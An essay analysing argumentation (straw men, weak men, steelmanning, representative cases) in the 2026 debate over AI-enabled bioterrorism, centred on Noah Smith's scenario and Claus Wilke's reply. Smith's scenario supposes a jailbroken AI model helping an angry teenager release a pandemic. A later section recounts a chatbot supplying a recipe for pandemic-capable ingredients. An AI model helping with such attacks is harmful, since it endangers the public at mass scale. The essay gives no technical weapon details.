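# Far-fetched examples in the debate about catastrophic AI misuse: straw men, representative scenarios and perceived risk

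## What a misuse scenario claims, and when a dismissal is unfair

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence means people deliberately using AI to cause harm on a very large scale, for example by starting an epidemic or crippling a country's power supply. It does not include harm that an AI system causes on its own. AI company executives, researchers and officials have warned about catastrophic misuse, and many of them explain it with a story. The attacker may be a terrorist cell, a disgruntled scientist or, in one exchange from 2026, an angry teenager who orders a "supervirus". Critics often answer the story, sometimes by laughing at it, and those who gave the warning then complain, sometimes rightly, that the critics have attacked a straw man.

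A story like this is a scenario, a specific account of how a harm could come about. It illustrates a risk claim, which is a general statement such as "AI raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic". Whether a scenario is silly or gripping and realistic doesn't determine whether the risk claim is true. Someone who forgets this may commit what logicians call the argument from fallacy, which is to infer that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is bad.

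People can also make a risk claim without telling a story. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government's short introduction to its public list of the most serious risks facing the country, states that AI can automate cyber-attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry. Because the passage describes no attacker, target or death toll, critics have nothing to ridicule, but readers also have little to picture.

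A misuse scenario has four parts that a critic can attack separately: the actor, the means, the route and the scale of the harm. The actor may be a novice, a trained scientist, an organised group or a state. The means are the tools, including the AI system, and the route is the chain of steps from intention to damage. Most objections address only one part. "Teenagers don't have laboratories" is an objection to the actor, and it doesn't address a worry about trained scientists. "That would kill dozens, not millions" is an objection to the scale. Objections to the means tend to affect the most scenarios. If AI gives people little uplift, meaning added ability compared with other available help such as internet search, every scenario that relies on that uplift becomes weaker.

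Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario *s* forms a triplet with its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. They added that each scenario is really a category. Their example is a pipe break in a plant, which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. On this view, a story about a teenager is one member of one category on a longer list, and a critic who refutes it has refuted only a small part of that list. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), an English local emergency-planning body, keeps a register with separate entries for smaller-scale, medium-scale and larger-scale attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear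 (CBRN) materials. Showing that the largest attack is implausible would not refute the other two entries.

This could make it too easy for the person giving the warning, who can always say that the real danger lies in some scenario nobody has mentioned. Kaplan and Garrick faced a similar argument from critics of a nuclear reactor safety study, who said that any list of accidents is finite and that they worried about the accidents missing from it. They answered by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves. They noted that one piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet, or it would already be on the list. Someone who gives up each misuse story as critics refute it, and falls back on unnamed others, therefore has to estimate the probability of those others and count the fact that none has happened so far as evidence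 about it.

### The straw man and its relatives

In the textbook sense, a straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position that a critic attacks instead of the real one. Suppose a biologist warns that AI could help a trained person get past some technical obstacles, and a critic replies that a chatbot can't grow a virus. The reply is true, but it rebuts a claim the biologist didn't make.

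Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a second form of the fallacy, in which the critic distorts no argument. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, explains that in the representation form the critic misstates the strength of a particular argument, while in the selection form the critic misstates the strength of the opposition in general by answering a relatively weak opponent. Philosophers now usually call the selection form a weak man, because the critic attacks a real but weak version of the opposing case as if it were the strongest. If a report gives five grounds for concern about misuse, a reviewer who refutes only the weakest and dismisses the whole report has attacked a weak man, even if every quotation is accurate. The tactic persuades listeners because they assume that a speaker who answers only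 one argument has picked the one that matters.

A hollow man is an invented position that no identifiable opponent holds. "Some people think anyone with a laptop can wipe out humanity" is a hollow man unless the speaker can name someone who thinks this. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, treat the phrase "some say" as the usual sign of a hollow man, since speakers can use it to avoid saying whose view they mean and so avoid being accused of lying.

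None of these moves is always a fallacy. Aikin and Casey give the case of a woman who has heard several arguments against gay marriage and picks out an especially bad one, from a blogger who feared that it would leave nothing to stop him marrying his box turtle. She mocks the argument without suggesting that the others are no better, which removes a bad argument from the discussion. On their account, such moves are fallacious when a speaker uses them to close the argument too early and paint the other side as not worth hearing. A security researcher who makes fun of a film plot about AI-built plagues and then turns to the serious cases has done nothing wrong. In their later book *Straw Man Arguments*, Aikin and Casey (2022) add that straw manning has no logical form of its own, so judging whether a dismissal is unfair requires finding out what the other side believes as well as looking at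 the wording.

Attacking a weak man can also be defended on the ground that the weaker argument is sometimes the prevalent one. The forum post *What are the limits of the weak man* quotes the writer Julian Sanchez making this point. Thomas Aquinas may offer better arguments for Christianity than most believers could, but Sanchez doubts that many people believe because of them. The post also sets out a scale for such criticism, based on whether some, many or most adherents of a viewpoint hold the foolish position. If most people who fear AI misuse picture a lone amateur with a chatbot, that scenario is worth arguing against because it is the common view, but doing so tells us little about what a specialist in epidemics has in mind.

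The misuse debate makes this harder because it has so many parties. A company executive, a campaigner, a virologist and a minister may all say "AI could help terrorists" and mean four different things. In *Polylogical fallacies*, Lewiński proposes that discussions with more than two parties have their own fallacies, including the "collateral straw man". A reply that represents the campaigner's claim accurately can still misrepresent the virologist, who agrees with the critic about the campaigner.

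### How far charity should go

The usual remedy for a straw man is to answer the steel man, the strongest version of the opposing position that its holders would accept. A critic who doubts that AI makes deliberate epidemics more likely would address the scenario of a patient, scientifically trained group instead of the one about a teenager, because specialists would rather defend that case.

Steelmanning grows out of an older idea, the principle of charity. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* takes the classic version from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who asked critics to make the best rather than the worst interpretation of what they study. Scriven's reasons were fairness and prudence. If a critic refutes a clumsy version of an argument, its author can repair it slightly and the critic has to start again. This is roughly what happens when a critic refutes a scenario about a teenager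 and is then given one about a graduate student. Charity settles ambiguities in the speaker's favour, but steelmanning may also amend what the speaker said. Skeptic Ink's blog post *Against Steelmanning* (2018) compares steel men with straw men, matching amendment that strengthens an argument with distortion that weakens it, and a fabricated strong version with a fabricated weak one.

That parallel should cause some unease, because improving a position still changes it. *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, by Stevens, distinguishes egocentric charity, which looks for what makes an argument strong in the interpreter's eyes, from emic charity, which looks for what makes it strong in the arguer's eyes. Stevens thinks each does harm alone. A critic who cares mostly about hacking might charitably rebuild a biologist's warning as one about hacking, and the biologist would not recognise it.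 A critic who only works out why the biologist is worried may never ask whether the worry is correct. Stevens recommends combining the two, for example by first understanding the other person's reasons and then looking for what in them could count as a reason for anyone. This is why the definition of a steel man needs to require that people who hold the original position would accept the improved version.

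Charity to one side of an argument can also easily be unfair to the other, which is the paradox in Lewiński's title. This can happen when an onlooker improves what one person said. Aikin and Casey call the faulty kind of improvement an iron man, and their example is a television interview in which the American politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Stahl, correctly objected that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor with a much better claim, that taxes fell overall during Reagan's years in office, and called Stahl dishonest. Replacing Cantor's claim with a better one made Stahl's accurate criticism look unfair.

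The same thing can happen in arguments about AI. Someone says that within a year any teenager will be able to make a supervirus, and a critic explains why this is nonsense. A third person objects that the critic has attacked a straw man, since surely the point was only that AI somewhat raises the chance of a deliberate epidemic. But the critic answered what the first speaker said. When speakers themselves retreat under pressure from a bold claim to a modest one, philosophers call it a motte-and-bailey, after a castle with a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and an easily defended mound (the motte).

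How charitably a critic should read a warning depends partly on who gives it and how. Ralph Johnson, one of the argumentation theorists whom Lewiński discusses, would reserve charity for fully expressed arguments from serious people on serious matters. He summarized his view as "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" Mass death is a serious matter, so only the other two conditions vary between warnings. A long technical report meets them easily. An offhand remark in an interview may not, and a critic who takes it at face value has some excuse.

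### Three meanings of "representative"

Critics who avoid all these faults can still object that an example isn't representative. "Representative" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people switch between them.

A typical case is the kind of misuse most likely to happen. In *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry from an earlier edition of the UK risk register, the Cabinet Office assesses that terrorists in the UK are more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised explosives, but that the country cannot rule out CBRN attacks. A knife attack is therefore a typical case of terrorism, though the government plans for CBRN attacks as well.

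A worst case is the most damaging outcome thought possible, whatever its probability. Planners seldom use it unmodified. The UK government plans around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which it defines as the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) warns that such a scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* objects that the method is subjective, since somebody has to decide what is reasonable. For AI misuse, that decision determines whether planners include an engineered pandemic or exclude it as too unlikely.

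A harm-weighted case is the kind of misuse that contributes most to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by damage. It can be far from typical. The invented figures below describe three classes of attack.

| Class | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.1% |
| B | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| C | 0.01% | 10 million | 1,000 | 99% |

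At these rates, there would be about 1,000 attacks of class A, 100 of class B and one of class C in ten thousand years. Someone who learned about attacks from the news would reasonably think of A as typical misuse. But the A attacks would kill 10,000 people in total, the B attacks 100,000 and the single C attack 10 million. A critic who points to A and someone who warns about C can both correctly call their example representative, because A accounts for most of the attacks and C for most of the deaths.

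Class C is also the worst case here, but a worst case need not contribute much to expected deaths. If we added a class D that would kill all eight billion people alive, with a yearly chance of one in a hundred billion, D would become the worst case. It would add 0.08 expected deaths a year, less than a tenth of what A contributes.

The harm-weighted argument is weak because it depends almost entirely on C's probability, and an event that comes once in ten thousand years leaves no record from which to estimate it. If the estimate is ten times too high, C still accounts for about 90% of expected deaths. If it is a hundred times too high, the true chance is one in a million a year, and C's expected deaths drop to 10, the same as B's. If it is a thousand times too high, C only ties with A, and B becomes the harm-weighted case, although hardly anyone was discussing B. The useful disagreement is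 therefore over whether C's annual chance is nearer one in ten thousand or one in a million, which neither side can settle by insisting on its favourite example.

Claims about AI risk are usually about how much AI changes a risk. On the same figures, doubling the chance of A would add one expected death a year, and so would raising the chance of C by one part in a thousand. A critic who says that AI "barely helps" with the largest attacks may well be right without answering the claim, because "barely" could mean far more or far less than one part in a thousand. The person warning of the risk is in no better position, since no one could directly measure an effect that small.

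Expected deaths are only one sensible way to measure a risk. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. In the invented example, the curve would show a yearly chance of about 11% for an attack that kills ten people or more, about 1% for a thousand or more, and 0.01% for ten million or more. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes. The critic's example and the warner's example both appear on such a curve, at opposite ends, so nobody has to choose one to represent the rest.

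Official registers also score likelihood and impact separately, but their likelihood scales are coarse for very unlikely events. The UK government assesses malicious risks over two years, and its lowest likelihood band covers anything under 0.2%. Over that period, class C has a chance of about 0.02%, or 0.0002% in the version where its probability is a hundred times lower. Both fall in the same box on the chart, although C accounts for nearly all the expected deaths in the first case and about half in the second.

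### A test for fairness

The definitions above suggest four questions to put to anyone who dismisses a misuse scenario.

1. Did anyone hold the view under attack? The critic should be able to name a person or a document. Otherwise the target is a hollow man, or a straw man if a real position lies somewhere behind it.
2. Is it the best version on offer? If a stronger one is easy to find, the critic needs a reason for passing it over, and the popularity of the weaker one can be such a reason.
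3. Does the objection reach the risk claim, or only the story? One way to check is to change the actor, the means, the route and the scale one at a time, and see whether the objection survives.
4. Does the critic say which of these is under attack?

An answer that fails the other questions can still be fair if it passes the last one. Someone can fairly say of almost any story, "This particular story is nonsense, and I'm leaving the wider worry aside." That may not be very informative, but it leaves the argument open, and Aikin and Casey locate the fault in closing it. By the same reasoning, a dismissal that quotes an opponent accurately can still be unfair if it lets the audience believe that the opponent had nothing better.

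People who choose frightening examples should face the same questions. Does the speaker, or anyone competent, believe that events could unfold as the story describes? Is this the best illustration of the risk claim, or only the one that listeners will find scariest? Does the evidence support the general claim, or just one striking detail of the plot? Does the speaker say whether the example is a typical case, a harm-weighted case or a worst case? Presenting class C as typical misleads the audience about how often such things happen, even if C deserves most of the attention. Someone who tells a story as a forecast, and retreats to the general claim only after a critic has refuted the story, has little ground to complain of a straw man.

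## The angry teenager and the supervirus: a close reading of one exchange in 2026

The teenager in the exchange comes from *Here's how we're all going to die* (Smith, 2026), published in late August by Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion. Smith imagines a 16-year-old in 2029 whose crush turns him down. The boy asks a jailbroken AI model, one without working safeguards, to help him destroy the human race. The model helps him, a pandemic spreads before anyone notices it, and civilisation collapses because treatment comes too late for most people.

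Smith meant this literally. He wrote that he had spent months describing the scenario to people without hearing a halfway convincing argument that it was far-fetched. He thought that if civilisation no longer exists in a few decades, something "at least passingly similar" will probably have destroyed it. He called himself fairly calm about most AI risks, but not about this one. Off the top of his head, he gave AI-enabled bioterror about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction.

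Those percentages cover every kind of attacker, so the risk claim could hold even without the teenager example. They are hard to assess because Smith gave no time period. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, and over ten years it is about 1% a year. Even the lower rate is ten times the yearly chance of the ten-million-death attack in the invented table above. Smith doesn't claim that his outlook is precise, and in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he half-jokingly blamed the gloom of an earlier post on a sick rabbit. That is no reason to think 10% is too high, but it is a reason not to rely much on the difference between 10% and, say, 3%.

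By October the example had changed from one bright teenager, as it was in August, to any dumb one. City Zero (2026), a reader on the newsletter platform Substack, replied to a post in which Smith worried about 18 months of "every dumb angry teenager" making and releasing deadly viruses. This version is much harder to defend because it requires AI to supply nearly all the skill.

### Wilke's reply

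Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, answered Smith on his blog within two weeks. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw (2026) approvingly quoted long passages of the reply and remarked that Smith should apparently stick to being an economist.

Wilke began with his credentials. Unlike Smith, he has designed viruses on a computer, and his job involves building and testing AI systems that design proteins. This experience is a good reason to listen to him on how hard such design is today, but a weaker reason to accept his view of what AI will be able to do in 2040. It also can't settle the matter when people with similar credentials disagree. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), a virologist who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, acknowledged Wilke's experience in both AI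 and synthetic virus design but still accused him of encouraging complacency. Wilke's appeal to expertise did little harm to his argument, though, because he went on to give reasons.

Wilke then wrote that a disgruntled teenager could already blow up a busy shopping mall with a conventional bomb, without any AI. He put the toll of attacks on that scale at between a couple of hundred and a couple of thousand dead, which is terrible but no threat to civilisation. His own comparison is a little far-fetched. The Oklahoma City bomb of 1995 killed 168 people, and the man who set it off was an army veteran with an accomplice. But the comparison does expose a gap in Smith's story, because Smith assumes that once angry teenagers can do something, one of them will. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and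 Resilience, as saying that terrorism is so rare because most people are "busy" and don't want to do it.

After discussing the bomb, Wilke turned to the underlying question of whether somebody could kill millions. He was "quite confident" that nobody need worry about this for another few decades, and he gave two arguments from biology. One is that viruses generally face a trade-off between how lethal they are and how easily they spread. He wrote that nobody has done the basic science needed to overcome this trade-off, and that an AI could not work out how without long and expensive experiments. He thinks people who believe otherwise have left science for religion.

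Wilke also argued that a virus kills the most people in total when it is only moderately lethal, because those with mild infections carry on as normal and spread it. On this reasoning, COVID's death toll was already close to the practical maximum, and he doubted that anyone could do more damage with an AI-designed virus.

If Wilke is right about the ceiling, Smith's collapse of civilisation can't happen, but mass death still can. COVID killed many millions of people, as Wilke says himself, and a deliberate epidemic of that size would belong with the ten-million-death attack that accounted for nearly all the expected deaths in the invented table. Wilke's reassurance about millions of deaths therefore depends entirely on his claim that designing such a virus is "virtually impossible". Someone who doubted that claim would still have a great deal to fear, even if they accepted the ceiling.

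The ceiling is in dispute too. In the interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange rejects the idea that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist, arguing that people could engineer things far worse than nature has produced. Smith and Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, make a related point in *AI biosecurity* (2026): natural pathogens kill by accident in the course of reproducing, whereas a designer could aim at killing. Evolution favors viruses that spread, but doesn't favor killing as such. Viruses that do both superbly might therefore be rare because biology forbids them, or simply because evolution has not favored them. Wilke's evidence that the trade-off has held so far fits both explanations, and nobody should carry out the experiment that would decide between them.

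Wilke also suggested a motive, writing that good public health practice is boring and doesn't sell Substack subscriptions, while fear-mongering about superviruses is a better way to make money online. Smith does sell subscriptions, and part of the August essay was for paying readers only. But people can profit from true warnings, so the charge is relevant to his choice of example, not to the size of the risk. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, published on 14 September, Smith (2026) wrote that "we" need to make sceptics "properly scared". He was arguing for safety, and this doesn't show that he was after money. Still, when a writer openly wants to frighten people, readers have reason to check whether he chose the scariest example rather than the one that best illustrates the risk.

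### Objections that outlast the teenager

Smith invented the teenager and defended him as realistic, so critics who laugh at the teenager don't misrepresent Smith. But they attack a weak man if they treat their ridicule as an answer to everyone who fears misuse. Belshaw comes close to this when, in summing up Wilke's case, he calls it a form of magical thinking to expect AI to create a virus that wipes everyone out. That may be a fair description of a story in which a chatbot does all the work, but it is a poor one of biologists who reach a similar conclusion by thinking about well-funded laboratories.

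City Zero, a reader, drew the distinction in two short paragraphs. City Zero found the teenager implausible because making a pathogen takes expertise, laboratories and money as well as a design, and then said that terrorist organisations able to get those things were more worrying. City Zero thought the important question was how far AI can narrow the gap between a digital design and physical production. The comment easily passes the fairness test, because City Zero specifies what is wrong with the example without dismissing the claim about risk.

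Sceptics used a similar character before Smith's essay appeared. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni asked whether a "disturbed, angry loner with a high school degree" could turn an AI's information into an effective weapon. He first set aside the possibility of another Bruce Ivins, the US Army biodefence scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. Asking what an untrained person could do is reasonable, but setting Ivins aside leaves out the kind of attacker that many specialists worry about most.

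In his interview, Moulange gives a reason to look at such people. He pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. In this picture, AI gives the biggest boost to people in the middle, who have real skill but have not reached the limit of what is possible. Suppose, for illustration, that AI triples everyone's odds of success. A novice's chance would rise from one in a thousand to about three in a thousand, an expert's from 95% to about 98%, and that of someone in the middle from 50% to 75%.

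By the same numbers, the person in the middle gained 25 percentage points and the novice only about 0.2, so novices as a group would add as many successes only if about 125 of them tried for every trained person who did. Smith's line about every angry teenager is, in effect, a bet that this many would. It could be right, because teenagers greatly outnumber people with advanced training in biology, but it depends on how many of them would try. In their December post, Smith and Naam assert that there is no shortage of people willing to tell AI to create deadly pathogens. The one individual they point to, Aafia Siddiqui, supports a worry about trained people better than one about teenagers, because she is a US-educated scientist. According to the journalist Annie Jacobsen, Siddiqui, who is now in an American prison, had plans for a biological weapon.

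Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who specialises in evolutionary engineering, bases his case on even more capable attackers, so objections to the teenager example don't apply to it. *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (Esvelt, 2026) starts with the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of researchers and continued after the country signed the treaty banning such weapons. He argues that vaccines and drugs usually work against pathogens that evolve blindly, but will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and design around them.

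Some of Wilke's objections still apply when the attacker changes, but with less force. He points out that the missing experiments are long and expensive, which rules out a boy in his bedroom but is much less of an obstacle to a government. The table sorts the main objections by how a change of attacker affects them.

| Objection | What it attacks | If the attacker is a trained group or a state | Kind of dispute |
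|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers have no laboratory or training | Actor | Mostly fails | Factual |
| Very few people want mass death | Actor | Needs separate evidence about groups and states | Factual |
| The basic science is missing and costly to do | Means | Weaker, since a state can pay | Factual |
| Lethal viruses spread less, and COVID was near the maximum | Scale | Holds, if true | Factual |
| The warning rests on stories and lacks evidence | Whole scenario | Depends on the evidence about that attacker | Burden of proof |
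| Fear sells subscriptions | The speaker | Irrelevant | Neither |

Kaelber shares much of Smith's worry but rejects the scale of the disaster Smith describes. He thinks AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that it can't invent new ones from nothing and that attackers still need physical supplies. *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026) therefore presents the danger as real but not civilisation-ending. Kaelber calls this a middle path, but he describes the two sides somewhat loosely. His "AI doomer" expects an AI more intelligent than any human to invent the supervirus, whereas Smith's model is behind the frontier and only follows orders. His dismissive biologist thinks AI adds nothing beyond what the best humans can do, but Wilke allows that somebody may one day do some harm with an AI-designed agent. Some people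 surely hold the positions Kaelber describes, but a reader who knew the exchange only from his article would have a distorted idea of it.

### Smith's five paraphrases

Smith was also answering critics, and the same test applies to him. He listed five reasons people give for not worrying: AI will make vaccines, doomsday viruses don't occur in nature, designing one is extremely hard, terrorists lack laboratory experience, and nobody has done it yet, so it must be harder than it looks. He said that these were his own paraphrases and that he didn't want to create straw men. He was honest to say so, but it does little to show that the paraphrases are fair. That depends on whether the people who hold these views would accept his wording.

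Smith linked to two people who had made the vaccine objection, so it is not a hollow man. He answered that work on a vaccine starts when people begin to die, and that distributing the COVID vaccines took months even after scientists knew how to make them. That is a good reply to anyone who expects a vaccine to solve everything, but it doesn't address the broader defence that Wilke later described, which includes disease surveillance, new antivirals and cleaner indoor air as well as vaccines. Some of these measures would be in place before an attack. Smith had a reason to answer the popular version of the objection rather than the best one, since he says he hears it whenever he raises the subject.

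The paraphrase "Doomsday viruses don't occur in nature" leaves out more of the objection. It sounds like the naive claim that whatever hasn't evolved can't exist. Wilke gives a mechanism, the trade-off, which biologists have debated since at least the early 1980s. Smith wrote before Wilke replied and so can't have distorted him, but a stronger version of the objection was already available. The paraphrase about difficulty is fair, and milder than Wilke's own "virtually impossible". The one about laboratory experience is too narrow, because City Zero's and Kaelber's objections also cover equipment and supplies, which a chatbot can't provide by explaining things well.

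Smith's last paraphrase leaves out the most important disagreement. In it, his critics infer from the absence of attacks that attacks are hard. Manheim's explanation is that hardly anyone wants to carry one out, and Transformer adds that those who do rarely have the skill. If difficulty has been holding people back, AI that makes the work easier could lead to many attacks, but it will change the number much less if the main reason is that almost nobody wants to attack. Smith's list omits this lack of motive, which is probably the best argument against worrying about teenagers in particular.

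In December Smith and Naam did worse. They ridiculed the attitude "I don't believe AI can kill us until we actually die" and called it very foolish. It would be, but they named nobody who holds it, which makes it a hollow man. Wilke, by contrast, argues that a particular kind of attack will be out of reach for a few decades, and he gives reasons.

### Who has to prove what

In mid-September the argument moved away from Smith's story. Sam Rodriques, a co-founder of FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, posted that he agreed with David Bellamy, another AI specialist with experience in synthetic virus design, that people are "totally miscalibrated" about the risk of AI designing dangerous viruses. He wrote that nobody should talk about AI-engineered bioweapons as if they were the literal end of the world. He was criticizing a real position rather than a straw man, given the title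 of Smith's essay.

"Miscalibrated" is a strange word for it, however. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate at 10% happen about one time in ten. Nobody can check that for a collapse of civilisation, which has never happened and could hardly happen often enough to measure a frequency. Rodriques could mean that people's estimates are too high, but he would need to support that with an argument about viruses or attackers. He also pointed to the benefits for medicine, which he expects to be far larger. Those benefits matter a great deal in deciding whether to restrict AI in biology, but they don't make an attack less likely.

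Esvelt answered Rodriques on 16 September, in a post that Smith and Naam quote at length. He wrote that he wished the sceptics were right and that he had wasted years building defences. He asked colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. He argued that a scientist may see no way to do it, and no evidence that others see one, but that this doesn't show that no one could, "especially if anyone cautious would stay silent".

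A sceptic reasonably asks how such an attack would work. Someone who knows a plausible answer should not publish it, because it might help an attacker, and so replies vaguely or not at all. The sceptic can't distinguish this person from someone who has no answer, and a cautious expert can't win the argument in public without publishing information that might help an attacker.

A small calculation shows how strongly the silence counts against a workable route. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that one exists, and that if it does, each person who knows about it has an independent 10% chance of revealing it. If ten people know, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 35%, and a reader who hears nothing should lower the probability of a route to about 26%. If thirty people know, the chance of complete silence is about 4%, and the probability of a route also falls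 to about 4%. If everyone who knows is certain to keep quiet, the probability stays at 50%. Esvelt's point can therefore explain why the evidence is missing and keep a reader from concluding too much from its absence, but it can't raise the probability above the reader's starting point.

Esvelt himself has given a reason to doubt that everyone would keep quiet. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that scientists have an incentive to find dangerous viruses and test whether proposed forms of attack would work, because controversial results get into the best journals. He saw no counter-incentive nearly as strong. If he is right, the lack of a public demonstration is stronger evidence than his September post allows, at least for routes that many scientists could discover. He would presumably reply that it is weak evidence about the future, since he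 thinks the same incentives will eventually lead scientists to learn how to build such agents.

He illustrated the September post with a picture of Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 after reading the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of practical atomic energy, and for the rest of his career he used secrecy and selective disclosure to guard against misuse. His story is strong evidence that eminent scientists can be wrong about what is possible, but it is almost no guide to how often a worried expert's silence conceals something real, because we remember Szilard for having been right. His selective disclosure is a more useful precedent. Szilard helped to bring the danger to President Roosevelt by letter in 1939, and experts today could likewise show their reasoning to a few trusted reviewers, including sceptics, who would report only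 whether it convinced them. Trials with novices can also measure how much AI helps on harmless tasks, without anyone revealing a dangerous method.

Esvelt had an argument that doesn't depend on secrecy. He conceded that any given design might fail, as most projects in biology do, but thought that enough "shots on goal" would add up to a serious problem. If each of a thousand attempts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, provided the attempts were independent. But if Wilke is right that biology imposes a ceiling, all thousand attempts to exceed it fail for the same reason, and making more of them doesn't help. Esvelt's argument therefore still depends on the factual dispute about the trade-off.

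The virologist Angela Rasmussen put the burden of proof on those who give the warnings. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she called biosecurity "scenarios" a euphemism for speculative fiction and said that, in her experience, people usually turn to them when they have no evidence. She then wrote her own, a satire that recasts AI companies as virus laboratories whose creations keep escaping, to argue that the companies' record gives them no standing to lecture virologists about self-regulation. Her complaint about evidence fits Smith's August story well but Esvelt less well, because the Soviet programme existed, although its existence doesn't show that anyone can make a pathogen able to end civilisation.

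The burden of proof depends on what each person is asking for. Someone who wants governments to restrict a useful technology should give them more than a story and a refusal to elaborate. Someone who tells the public that a catastrophe is impossible for decades is also making a strong claim and should give reasons for it, as Wilke did. Esvelt only asked colleagues to stop being so sure, which takes much less evidence to justify than Smith's 10%.

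### The Riemann hypothesis and the next few decades

In December Smith and Naam argued that pushback from biologists is little comfort, because experts keep underestimating how fast AI will master their fields. Their main example is an October interview in which Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted that AI would probably take until 2050 to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI proved it weeks later. They add that biologists have made the same kind of mistake, citing a forecasting study in which experts predicted that AI would match top virologists at troubleshooting years later than it did.

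This is a good reason not to rely heavily on Wilke's timeline. "Another few decades" is the same sort of estimate as Tao's, from the same sort of expert, and Tao's was wrong by more than twenty years. The examples would be stronger evidence if they were part of a full count that included forecasts that expected progress too soon, such as the many promises that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2020.

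It weakens the rest of Wilke's case much less. Mathematicians can check a proof by reasoning alone, or have a computer check it. Wilke objected that the necessary biological knowledge doesn't exist yet and that only slow, costly experiments will produce it. An AI could reason far better than any biologist and still have to wait for laboratory results. Evidence that AI can get by with fewer experiments would answer him more directly. Smith and Naam cite one example, an OpenAI preprint that reports laboratory tests of proteins the company's general-purpose models had designed. But designing a working protein is much easier than designing an epidemic. And if the trade-off between lethality and spread really is a law of biology, an AI could not design around it, however intelligent it was.

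Smith and Naam concede that "Biology is not math", and say that if it were, everyone would already be dead. They then make an argument that does not depend on Tao or the teenager. They write that societies should plan for what AI will be able to do by the time a robust defence is in place, and pay less attention to what it can do today. This argument is sound and brings them closer to Wilke than either side's tone suggests. If a defence takes fifteen years to build and the danger is thirty years off, the work has to start within fifteen years, and sooner if Wilke's forecast proves no more accurate than Tao's.

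Their lists of defences overlap as well. Wilke wants surveillance, vaccination, research on rapid vaccines and antivirals, and cleaner indoor air, and Smith and Naam want early warning, vaccines, treatments and sterilised indoor air. But Smith and Naam don't believe these defences can make human bodies secure, so they also want people to work as hard as possible to prevent anyone from creating such weapons. That could mean limits on AI models and biological research, which would cost much more than better ventilation if the threat turned out to be imaginary.

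## Who else picks which example: executives, officials, biologists and security specialists

Smith asked his readers to imagine an attacker, whereas Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had shown officials a physical example three years earlier. In the spring of 2023 he brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube to a White House briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe.

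Esvelt, the MIT biologist, had bought the ingredients for the demonstration, and they could not infect anyone without technical laboratory work. The demonstration showed officials that a chatbot could name the ingredients and that an MIT professor could get them, but not whether a novice could have done the rest or whether an ordinary internet search would have turned up the same recipe.

In *Biological weapons from AI?*, the pseudonymous chemist and blogger Chemjobber (2024) wrote "God it's easy to fool non-scientists" and thought that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant. It is fair to object that ingredients are a long way from a weapon, but the comparison goes too far, because a strawberry plant poses no security risk. Chemjobber's better objection was that university libraries probably hold more useful information than a chatbot. This objection is about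 uplift, so it would apply to any attacker. But Chemjobber was judging the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's, and allowed for having to "eat my words".

The details of the story of the box have changed as people have retold it. The Bloomberg passage that Chemjobber quotes names Anthropic's Claude as the chatbot. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) names OpenAI's ChatGPT and identifies Esvelt as the person asking the questions. These differences hardly affect the argument, but they suggest that audiences remember the test tubes better than the point the test tubes were meant to prove.

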